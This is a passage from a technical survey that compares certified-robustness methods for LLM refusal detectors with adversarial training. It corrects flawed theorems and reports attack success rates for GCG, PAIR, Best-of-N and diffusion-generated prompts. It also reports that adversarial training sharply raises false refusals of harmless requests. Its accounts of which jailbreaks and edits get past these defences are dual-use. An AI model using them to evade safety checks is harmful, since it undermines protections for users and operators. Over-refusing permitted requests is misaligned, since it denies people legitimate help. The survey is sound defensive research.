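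*α* ≥ 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929.

One copy falls just short of the operator's target. Two copies give 99.5%, because the formula counts a tie as a success for the defence. Ten copies, the number Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest, give about 99.998%.

These figures depend heavily on the fitted curve. If the attack survived until 12 characters of the suffix had changed, the lower bound on *α* would fall to 24%. With ten copies, the defence's guaranteed probability of success would then be only 7%.

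The type of alteration matters too. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also fit a curve for changes to one continuous block of characters, and it falls to 5% only after 28 changes. The defence in the example alters 24 characters, so it cannot meet the condition. The curve levels off at 4.3%, so the condition cannot be met for any *ε* below that.

A more basic problem is that the curve averages over many suffixes, whereas the guarantee needs a bound for the suffix the attacker uses. Suppose that, after enough changes, 90% of suffixes always fail and the other 10% still succeed half the time. The average success rate is only 5%, but for that 10% the vote is about equally likely to go either way, and an attacker who tests suffixes in advance would keep those.

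A new attack can also have a different curve. In the PAIR attack, one language model rewords a request until another complies. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that PAIR's success generally declined more slowly and levelled off higher. The attack relies on how the request is worded, so changing a few characters does little to stop it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra state that the fitted values apply only to the tested combination of model and attack, and that operators need to refit the curve for their own setting. They also exclude attackers who adapt their suffix to the defence's altered copies.

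The calculation is therefore useful for estimating how many copies would stop a known attack, but it isn't a certificate.

### The faulty condition in Certified Semantic Smoothing

Certified Semantic Smoothing (CSS), the method in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, makes no assumption about how fragile an attack is. It keeps the system prompt and chat template fixed and shows the model only a random selection of the user's tokens. It repeats this with many random selections and refuses or complies by majority vote. Additional training helps the model judge a prompt from this partial input.

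In the reported results, with 70% of the tokens visible, GCG's success rate against Llama-3-8B fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while accuracy on harmless tasks fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%. On the GCG prompts, certified accuracy was 89.4% and the average radius was 14.6 tokens. The paper's text doesn't always match its tables. For example, the text gives SmoothLLM's certified accuracy as 4.2%, but the table lists it as 62.1% and the average radius as 4.2.

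The condition for the radius has a more serious error. Let *N* be the number of user tokens, *k* the number shown in each copy and *R* the number the attacker substitutes. The probability that a copy shows none of the substituted tokens is

*P*(*Z* = 0) = C(*N* − *R*, *k*)/C(*N*, *k*).

Let *p*_A be the winning answer's share of the copies and *p*_B the runner-up's. According to the printed theorem, the decision is safe from *R* substitutions if

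*p*_A − *p*_B > 1 − 2*P*(*Z* = 0).

A small example shows that this can't be right. If a request has ten tokens, each copy shows five of them, and the attacker substitutes one, then 126 of the 252 ways to choose five tokens leave out the substituted one, so *P*(*Z* = 0) is one half. The right side of the condition is then zero, and any positive lead would be enough for a certificate.

Suppose the model flags all 126 copies that show the word "bomb" and 25 of the others. That is 151 of 252, or 60%, so the system refuses and the printed condition certifies the refusal. If the attacker replaces "bomb" with a word that causes the model to classify those 126 copies as harmless, only 25 flagged copies remain. The system then complies after one substitution, although the certificate ruled this out.

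The standard condition for this kind of smoothing is

*p*_A − *p*_B > 2 − 2*P*(*Z* = 0).

In the worst case, every copy that shows a substituted token changes its answer. The winner's share can then fall by 1 − *P*(*Z* = 0) while the runner-up's share rises by the same amount, so the lead has to exceed twice that amount. In the example, the lead would have to be greater than 1, so even a unanimous vote can't certify this request against one substitution.

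The paper's own proof leads to the standard condition, which is then wrongly described as matching the theorem. A later approximation in the same analysis also starts from 2. But the algorithm that computes the radii uses the wrong condition, so the reported radii are not valid certificates.

The size of the error depends on how many tokens each copy shows. The table's second column gives the largest radius the standard condition allows for any model, and the third gives the limit under the printed condition if all 100,000 copies agree. Both are upper limits for prompts of any length, at the paper's 99.9% confidence.

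| Share of tokens shown | Limit, standard condition | Limit, printed condition | Reported median radius | Reported average radius on GCG prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 90 | 28 | – |
| 30% | 1 | 26 | 21 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 13 | 15 | 18.4 |
| 70% | 0 | 7 | 8 | 14.6 |

With half or more of the tokens visible, majority voting can't certify even one substitution. The reported radii for 50% and 70% are larger than the printed condition allows, even with 100,000 copies, so the wrong formula alone doesn't explain them. The measured drop in GCG's success may still be real, but it isn't a guarantee.

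Correcting the formula would not extend the guarantee to insertions. The paper describes its distance as counting substitutions, insertions and deletions, but defines it as the number of positions at which two prompts of equal length differ. Like other substitution-only guarantees, this one therefore does not cover even a single inserted token.

### Padding that turns suffixes into substitutions

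*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, describes Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing (DCRS), which selects random subsets of tokens and adds random noise to their embeddings. Its certificate assumes limits on both the number of changed tokens and how far their embeddings move, so it can distinguish a slight change from a drastic one. DCRS handles added text by padding the prompt.

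*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) explains the same kind of padding for a related method. The system first pads every prompt with empty tokens to a fixed length. An attacker's suffix replaces some of these, so adding three tokens counts as three substitutions. The resulting certificate depends on the length of the suffix, not the length of the original request.

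Padding works only for additions at the end, because text inserted earlier still shifts everything after it. The proof also assumes that adding text leaves the original tokens unchanged, but a tokenizer may merge the first added letters with the last word of the request.

Typos inside the request can also fall outside DCRS's guarantee, as they can with other certificates based on embedding distance, so DCRS gives no radius in characters.

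### Estimated stability in CluCERT

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies a language model's answers against word substitutions. It first uses a language model to pick out the most important words and discards the rest. It then makes copies with some of the remaining words replaced by synonyms, groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group for the vote.

Their condition resembles the standard one for CSS:

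*p*_A − *p*_B > 2*γ*(1 − *P*(*Z* = 0)).

The new factor *γ* is the highest probability that the answer changes when a copy retains one of the attacker's words. If *γ* is 1, the condition is the standard one. A smaller *γ* gives a larger radius, so the guarantee depends on knowing that *γ* is below 1.

Wang and colleagues define *γ* as a worst case over all permitted texts and copies. For a deterministic system, each answer either changes or stays the same, so *γ* is 1 if even one permitted substitution changes one copy's answer. In practice, they replace this worst case with the winning answer's share of the vote on the original text. They justify this estimate by assuming that the copies' answers are approximately independent of whether those copies retain the words the attacker changed. This assumption fails when the attacker deliberately changes the words that determine the answer, as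 an attacker would.

Suppose there are two possible answers, one of them has 75% of the vote, and 30% of the copies retain a substituted word. In the worst case, the winner's share falls to 45% and the decision changes. But with *γ* set to 0.75, the system calculates a minimum of 52.5% and issues a certificate.

Another problem is that the radius applies to the shortened text, which keeps the words the language model selects as most important. Changing one word of the full request might change that selection, which could change several words of the shortened text at once. Grouping the copies creates a similar problem. The theorem limits how far the vote can shift over all copies, but the system counts only the largest group, and an edit to the request may change which group is largest.

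With GPT-3.5, the average radius was 3.51 words for news topics, 1.58 for film review sentences and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues present the method as useful against jailbreaks, but none of these radii are for refusals. The method assumes a fixed number of words, so adding a space can put a request outside the guarantee.

### The missing step in Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

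Lin, Niu and colleagues tried to reduce the damage that SmoothLLM does to ordinary answers. Their defence alters random characters and words in each copy of the prompt, then repairs the copy by correcting, paraphrasing, translating or summarizing it. The model replies to each repaired copy. If most replies are refusals, the system returns one of them. Otherwise, it answers the original prompt.

The theorem concerns the number of copies needed for a reliable vote. If each copy leads to a refusal with probability *α*, then *N* copies lead to a refusal with probability at least 1 − *ε* provided that

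*α* ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/*ε*)/(2*N*)).

With ten copies and *ε* at 0.05, *α* has to be at least 88.7%. The formula can't guarantee 95% with fewer than six copies, because *α* would have to be above 100%, so it doesn't cover the faster two-copy version that Lin, Niu and colleagues also tested. An exact calculation like SmoothLLM's could give a guarantee for two copies, but it would still need a value for *α*.

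Lin, Niu and colleagues assume that *α* rises at least in proportion to how much a prompt is altered; they don't prove that it is high for an attacked prompt. They call the rate a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a quantity can change and doesn't ensure that it rises. Knowing *α* for one prompt also wouldn't determine its value after a one-character change, so the theorem gives no edit set and no radius.

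In experiments, however, the best version of the defence reduced GCG's success rate to between 0% and 1% on three open models. Accuracy on harmless instructions fell from 38.1% to 36.7% for Vicuna and from 63.2% to 61.2% for GPT-3.5, a much smaller loss than with erase-and-check or SmoothLLM. But AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that combines several jailbreak strategies, still succeeded 38% of the time against Vicuna. For many of the prompts that succeeded, *α* was probably below one half, in which case more copies would make a refusal less likely.

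## Compare a certificate with adversarial training

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes adversarial training as the basic defence against jailbreaks. Developers search for inputs that make a model fail, train the model to handle them correctly, and repeat. The finished model runs as fast as before, whereas a smoothed refusal detector may have to examine 100,000 copies of each request. A certificate is worth the extra computation only if it protects against attacks that adversarial training misses.

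### A search inside the training loop

Adversarial training is a *min-max* problem. The *loss* ℓ(*θ*, *x*′, *y*) measures how wrong a model with weights *θ* is on an altered input *x*′ whose correct answer is *y*. For each training input *x*, an inner step looks for the string in the edit set with the highest loss, and an outer step adjusts the weights to lower that loss. In symbols, the aim is

min_*θ* E[max ℓ(*θ*, *x*′, *y*)],

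where E is the average over the training inputs and the maximum runs over every *x*′ with *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *k*.

Edit sets are usually too large to compute the maximum loss exactly, so adversarial training uses an attack to find a string with high loss. The loss on that string may still be far below the true maximum. Certified training instead calculates an upper bound on the maximum loss, using interval bounds or a similar method, and trains the model to lower that bound. If the bound falls far enough, no string in the edit set can change the model's decision. But if the bound is too far above the true maximum, certified training reduces the model's accuracy to protect against inputs that no allowed edit can produce.

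Searching for attacks is slow for text. Attacks on images use gradients to adjust every pixel slightly, but a letter can't change slightly, so an attack on text has to choose among separate alternatives. Jia and colleagues left adversarial training out of their experiments because a search at every training step would have taken too long. They note that earlier researchers trained models on character edits from a fast attack, and that a search that used more computation still fooled those models.

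### Changes to embeddings and hidden states

For a language model, the correct answer to a harmful request is a safe reply. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, set out the training objective. Each example contains a harmful request, a harmful reply *h* and a safe reply *s*. The search looks for the altered request *x*′ that makes *h* most likely, and training then lowers

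−log *p*(*s*|*x*′) − log(1 − *p*(*h*|*x*′)).

This sum falls as the safe reply becomes more likely and the harmful one less likely. Another term rewards good answers to ordinary requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise score well.

Searching for *x*′ among real strings takes a lot of computation, so *continuous adversarial training* searches among embeddings. It adds a vector of length at most *ε* to each token's embedding and uses gradients to find the vectors that make the harmful reply most likely. The number of tokens stays fixed, so the search never tries a typo that splits a token. Fu and Wang offer a partial explanation of why this training still helps against altered text. For a simplified transformer that solves regression problems, they prove an upper limit on the average error under attack, and the limit falls as the *ε* used in training grows. This result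 doesn't certify any decision of a real language model.

*Latent adversarial training* alters the hidden states inside the network instead. One set-up, described in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), alters the embeddings and the hidden states at three later layers. It finds each change in 16 gradient steps, limits the change to a length of 6, and trains the model for 500 steps. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that changes found in this way produce too narrow a range of harmful behaviour, which limits what the model learns to resist. *MixAT* (2025) trains on altered text and altered embeddings together, after finding that models trained on only one generalized less well.

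### What a fair comparison requires

The comparison has to use the same base model and the same edit set for both methods. It also has to include accuracy on unaltered inputs and, for a refusal system, false refusals.

If one model's certified accuracy is higher than the adversarially trained model's accuracy under attack, the certified model is more robust, whatever attacks people invent later. If it is lower, the comparison doesn't show which model is more robust, because a stronger attack might reverse the order. The evaluator should therefore use the strongest attack available, not only the one used in training. For large edit sets, even results from that attack may be weak evidence of robustness. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites Carlini's (2024) observation that it is unclear how to check whether a language model has become robust to jailbreaks, because finding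 the worst text is so hard.

On small edit sets, an exhaustive check gives the exact answer for both models.

### Results from small classifiers

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues ran such a check in 2019. They trained the same kind of small convolutional network in four ways and tested each version on film review sentences with up to three keyboard typos and news items with up to two. Both the adversarial training and the test under attack used HotFlip, a fast attack that looks for damaging substitutions.

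| Training | Film reviews: unaltered | Under attack | On every variant | News: unaltered | Under attack | On every variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| Random typos added | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| Certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

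On the film reviews, adversarial training looks slightly better than certified training under attack, and it loses less accuracy on unaltered text. But about two thirds of the sentences that survived the attack had another altered version that the adversarially trained network misclassified. The network had learned to withstand HotFlip, but not typos in general. For example, HotFlip found no edit that changed the network's decision on "you've seen them a million times", but changing "seen" to "sern" reversed it.

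The gap was much smaller on the news items and almost disappeared when the researchers allowed up to three synonym substitutions in the film reviews. In that test, the adversarially trained network was right on every variant of 74.6% of the sentences, compared with 76.5% for certified training, and it was more accurate on unaltered sentences (85.0% against 81.7%). Each sentence had at most 5,136 variants, while some had 1.4 million in the typo test. Adversarial training therefore seems to work well when an attack can cover most of the edit set, but free character edits produce far larger sets than keyboard typos do.

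Jia and colleagues compared certified training with *data augmentation*, which adds randomly altered inputs to the training data without looking for the worst ones. They added four altered copies of each film review, with words replaced by similar ones. An attack left the augmented network with 35.2% accuracy, well below the 74.2% that could be proved after certified training. Using as many as 64 copies still did not produce high robustness. Augmentation did much better on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The best augmented model kept 70.8% accuracy under attack, and the best certified accuracy was 72.7%. The attack could change only one of the two sentences, so there were far fewer combinations to cover than in a long review.

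An attack can also cost more than a certificate. Attacking 1,000 film reviews took over three hours, whereas certifying them took five seconds.

Neither study allowed insertions or deletions. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues allowed both, using an attack called Charmer that can make any character edit. They trained BERT on film review sentences with one edit chosen by Charmer, and compared it with BERT trained against TextGrad, an attack that replaces whole tokens.

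| Training of BERT | Accuracy on unaltered text | Success of one-edit character attack | Success of token attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| Against character edits | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| Against token replacements | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Adversarial training helped only against the kind of edit it used. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues conclude that training on token replacements makes a model less robust to character edits, but the difference of about three points is smaller than the variation between their five training runs.

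The BERT model trained on character edits still classified about 69% of all sentences correctly after the attack, if the success rate counts only sentences it classified correctly beforehand. The LipsLev network of Abad Rocamora and colleagues classified 70% of the same dataset's sentences correctly before any attack, and could certify 14.6% at one edit. The base models differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it shows how much accuracy an operator can lose by choosing a network simple enough for LipsLev. The 69% is an upper bound, but with one edit allowed, a typical sentence in this dataset has only about 20,000 variants. Running BERT on all of them would give the exact figure, and would certify every sentence whose variants it all classified correctly.

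### Adversarially trained language models

Recent tests of adversarially trained language models include character edits, but only random ones. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested several training methods on 100 harmful requests. One of their attacks, introduced in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), tries many random variations of a prompt, using changes such as shuffled text and altered capitalization. The table gives the share of requests for which each attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B. The last column gives the share of harmless requests answered in XSTest, a set of questions that can sound dangerous.

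| Training | Random variations | GCG suffixes | Prompts from a diffusion model | Any attack tested | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 99% | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Altered embeddings | 0% | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Altered hidden states | 0% | 9% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Altered text and embeddings (MixAT) | 2% | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Varied prompts and altered embeddings (DAT) | 0% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

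The drop from 99% to between 0% and 2% carried over to edits that the embedding search never tried. The embedding search seems to be responsible for the drop, because when Hu and colleagues trained on the varied prompts alone, random variations still succeeded for 88% of the requests.

Random variations can miss the one edit that changes an answer, so the results for deliberately chosen edits could be quite different. Nobody appears to have published a test of an adversarially trained language model on every one-edit variant of a prompt.

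The diffusion model, which writes natural prompts likely to lead to a given harmful reply, broke most of the earlier defences. Hu and colleagues designed their method, DAT, to resist such prompts by training on them. DAT did much better, but its training prompts came from the same technique as the attack, so the 32% may understate the risk from other kinds of natural prompts.

False refusals rose sharply under every method. Llama-3-8B failed to answer 34% of the harmless requests before adversarial training and between 54% and 56% after it. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than three points and in one case rose slightly, so a developer who looked only at such tests would miss the increase in false refusals. Qwen2.5-14B showed the same pattern, and the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 74.8% to between 38.8% and 54.4%.

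Defences are harder to maintain against attackers with full access to the system. With such access, an attack by Chen and colleagues reduced most of the tested deterministic defences to nearly 0% robustness. They caution that these defences may still be useful, since real attackers usually have less information.

### Detectors trained on altered text

Developers of refusal detectors often use data augmentation. *AprielGuard* (2025), for example, describes a detector trained on text with typing errors, other character noise and digits in place of letters.

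The benefit of adversarial training can be narrow, as with the detector *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. Its developers trained it on Russian text garbled as if typed in the wrong keyboard layout. The test used almost the same substitutions, differing in six letters, and the detector missed 67.5% of the harmful requests. After the developers matched the two sets of substitutions and adjusted the mix of training data, it missed 12.5%.

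The training data also affects false refusals. The detector wrongly flagged 13.9% of altered harmless requests in a Russian test set, compared with 1.6% of unaltered ones. In repeated rounds of training, reducing missed harmful requests tended to increase false alarms, and vice versa. All the versions had 0.6 billion parameters, so a larger model might do better.

Tao and colleagues measured a similar limit in BERT. When a tenth of the characters were altered at random, the model kept 52% of its normal performance without training on character noise and 59% with it. This training did not help against word-level noise. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise worked just as well against character noise and preserved robustness to word changes, so the mixture is the better choice.

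### A change of design can beat more training

Ordinary typos can mislead a detector that depends on a single hidden state. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) studied a probe that reads Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state at the end of the user's message and labels the message malicious or harmless. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious messages. It caught 85.4% after an average of 3.3 edits per message, such as mistyped letters and wrong punctuation.

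The position of the edits explains much of this loss. A typo turned the hidden state at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect fell to less than 15% of that within about ten tokens. Most of the edits were near the end of the message, close to where the probe takes its reading.

David and colleagues first retrained the probe on messages with random combinations of such edits. The loss shrank from 12.0 to 3.7 points, and accuracy on unaltered messages did not fall. They then added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after each message and retrained the probe to read the hidden state at the end of that text. The loss was then 0.6 points, although the new training data contained no typos. The added text doesn't affect the model's answer, because the system removes it from the model's memory before the reply begins.

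Both remedies were tested against random edits, so neither gives a guarantee. Typos spread across the message are a different problem. With a typo in every second word, the original probe lost 6.9 points, a detector that averaged over every token lost 16.8, and one that could weight tokens differently lost 3.8. Unfamiliar kinds of message hurt performance more than any of these typos did. On datasets left out of training, the original probe caught only 38.9% of malicious messages at the same false-alarm rate, even without typos.

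The same typos sometimes changed whether the model itself refused. David and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, with and without typos, to three models with up to about eight billion parameters, and compared 294 pairs of replies. In 27 pairs the model switched between refusing and complying, and 15 of those switches were towards compliance, mostly when every second word had a typo.

### Breadth against certainty

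Hu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both worked with Llama-3-8B, but their results are hard to compare:

| | Adversarial training on embeddings | Smoothed detector |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tested | Whether the reply is harmful | Whether the detector flags the request |
| Character edits | Random variations, often many edits at once | Any substitutions, up to 3.16 characters on average |
| Evidence | No successful attack on 100 requests | A proof for each of 50 requests, with 99% confidence |
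| Harmless requests | 46.4% answered in XSTest, down from 66.0% | No test on requests separate from those used to set the threshold |
| Work for each harmless request | One ordinary reply | Up to 100,000 altered copies |

A fair test could give both systems the same requests and allow one character substitution anywhere in each request. At five seconds per reply, checking all 5,641 versions of a 60-character request on the adversarially trained model would take about eight hours. Running both systems on the same XSTest questions could then measure their false refusals.

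Adversarial training defends against a broader range of attacks than a certificate does. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, it cut the success rate of PAIR, which rewords the whole request, from 30% to between 3% and 15%. Such rewordings change far more characters than any certified radius for short requests covers. But developers can't say in advance which rewordings the training will protect against, and the prompts from the diffusion model got past most of the defences.

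A certificate can be sound and still give almost no protection against an attacker who ignores the limits it assumes. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues used Charmer to attack the robust encodings of Jones and colleagues, which replace each word with a common form. Charmer succeeded on only 0.96% of sentences when it obeyed the limits that the encodings assume, but on 88.9% when it could also change the first letter of a word.

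An operator worried about accidental typos and unfamiliar wording will therefore usually get more from adversarial training. A certificate is more valuable when even one edit that defeats a refusal would be serious and someone has to show that no such edit exists, as with a fixed list of especially dangerous requests.

### Train the model behind the certificate

An operator can use both methods, because a smoothing certificate holds for any base model. *RS-Del* and its successors train the base model on altered copies so that it gives the winning answer on more of them. This training guarantees nothing by itself, but it can increase the certified radius. With random deletion, a majority vote and a noise rate of 0.9, raising the winning answer's share of the copies from 80% to 95% raises the radius from 3 to 5.

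The choice of noise affects how much this lowers accuracy. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that SAFER, which swaps words for synonyms at random, lost up to 14 points of accuracy on unaltered text, from 96% to 82%. The paper attributes this to SAFER's chains of synonyms, which connect many words with unrelated meanings. The paper's method, CISS, certified 76.45% of film reviews against word substitutions, about seven points more than the next best method.

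A refusal detector's training set should include altered harmless requests as well as altered harmful ones. Otherwise the detector may learn to flag any damaged text, which would increase both the radius and the number of false refusals. A very low threshold makes false refusals even more likely, because a few flagged copies are then enough for a refusal.

Training can also target the exact strings on which a certificate depends. The character-erasing detector proposed earlier certifies a 60-character request against any one edit if its filter flags the request and all 60 versions with one character missing. Training can include all of these strings, so the inner step of the min-max problem can find the true maximum without an attack. Nobody appears to have tested this, but running the certification step on a given request would immediately show whether the training had worked for that request.

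A certified detector can also screen requests for an adversarially trained model. The detector refuses every string within the certified radius of a certified request, and adversarial training gives some protection beyond that radius. But false refusals add up. If the detector wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests and the model wrongly refuses 10%, together they wrongly refuse between 10% and 15%, depending on how much the two sets of refused requests overlap.
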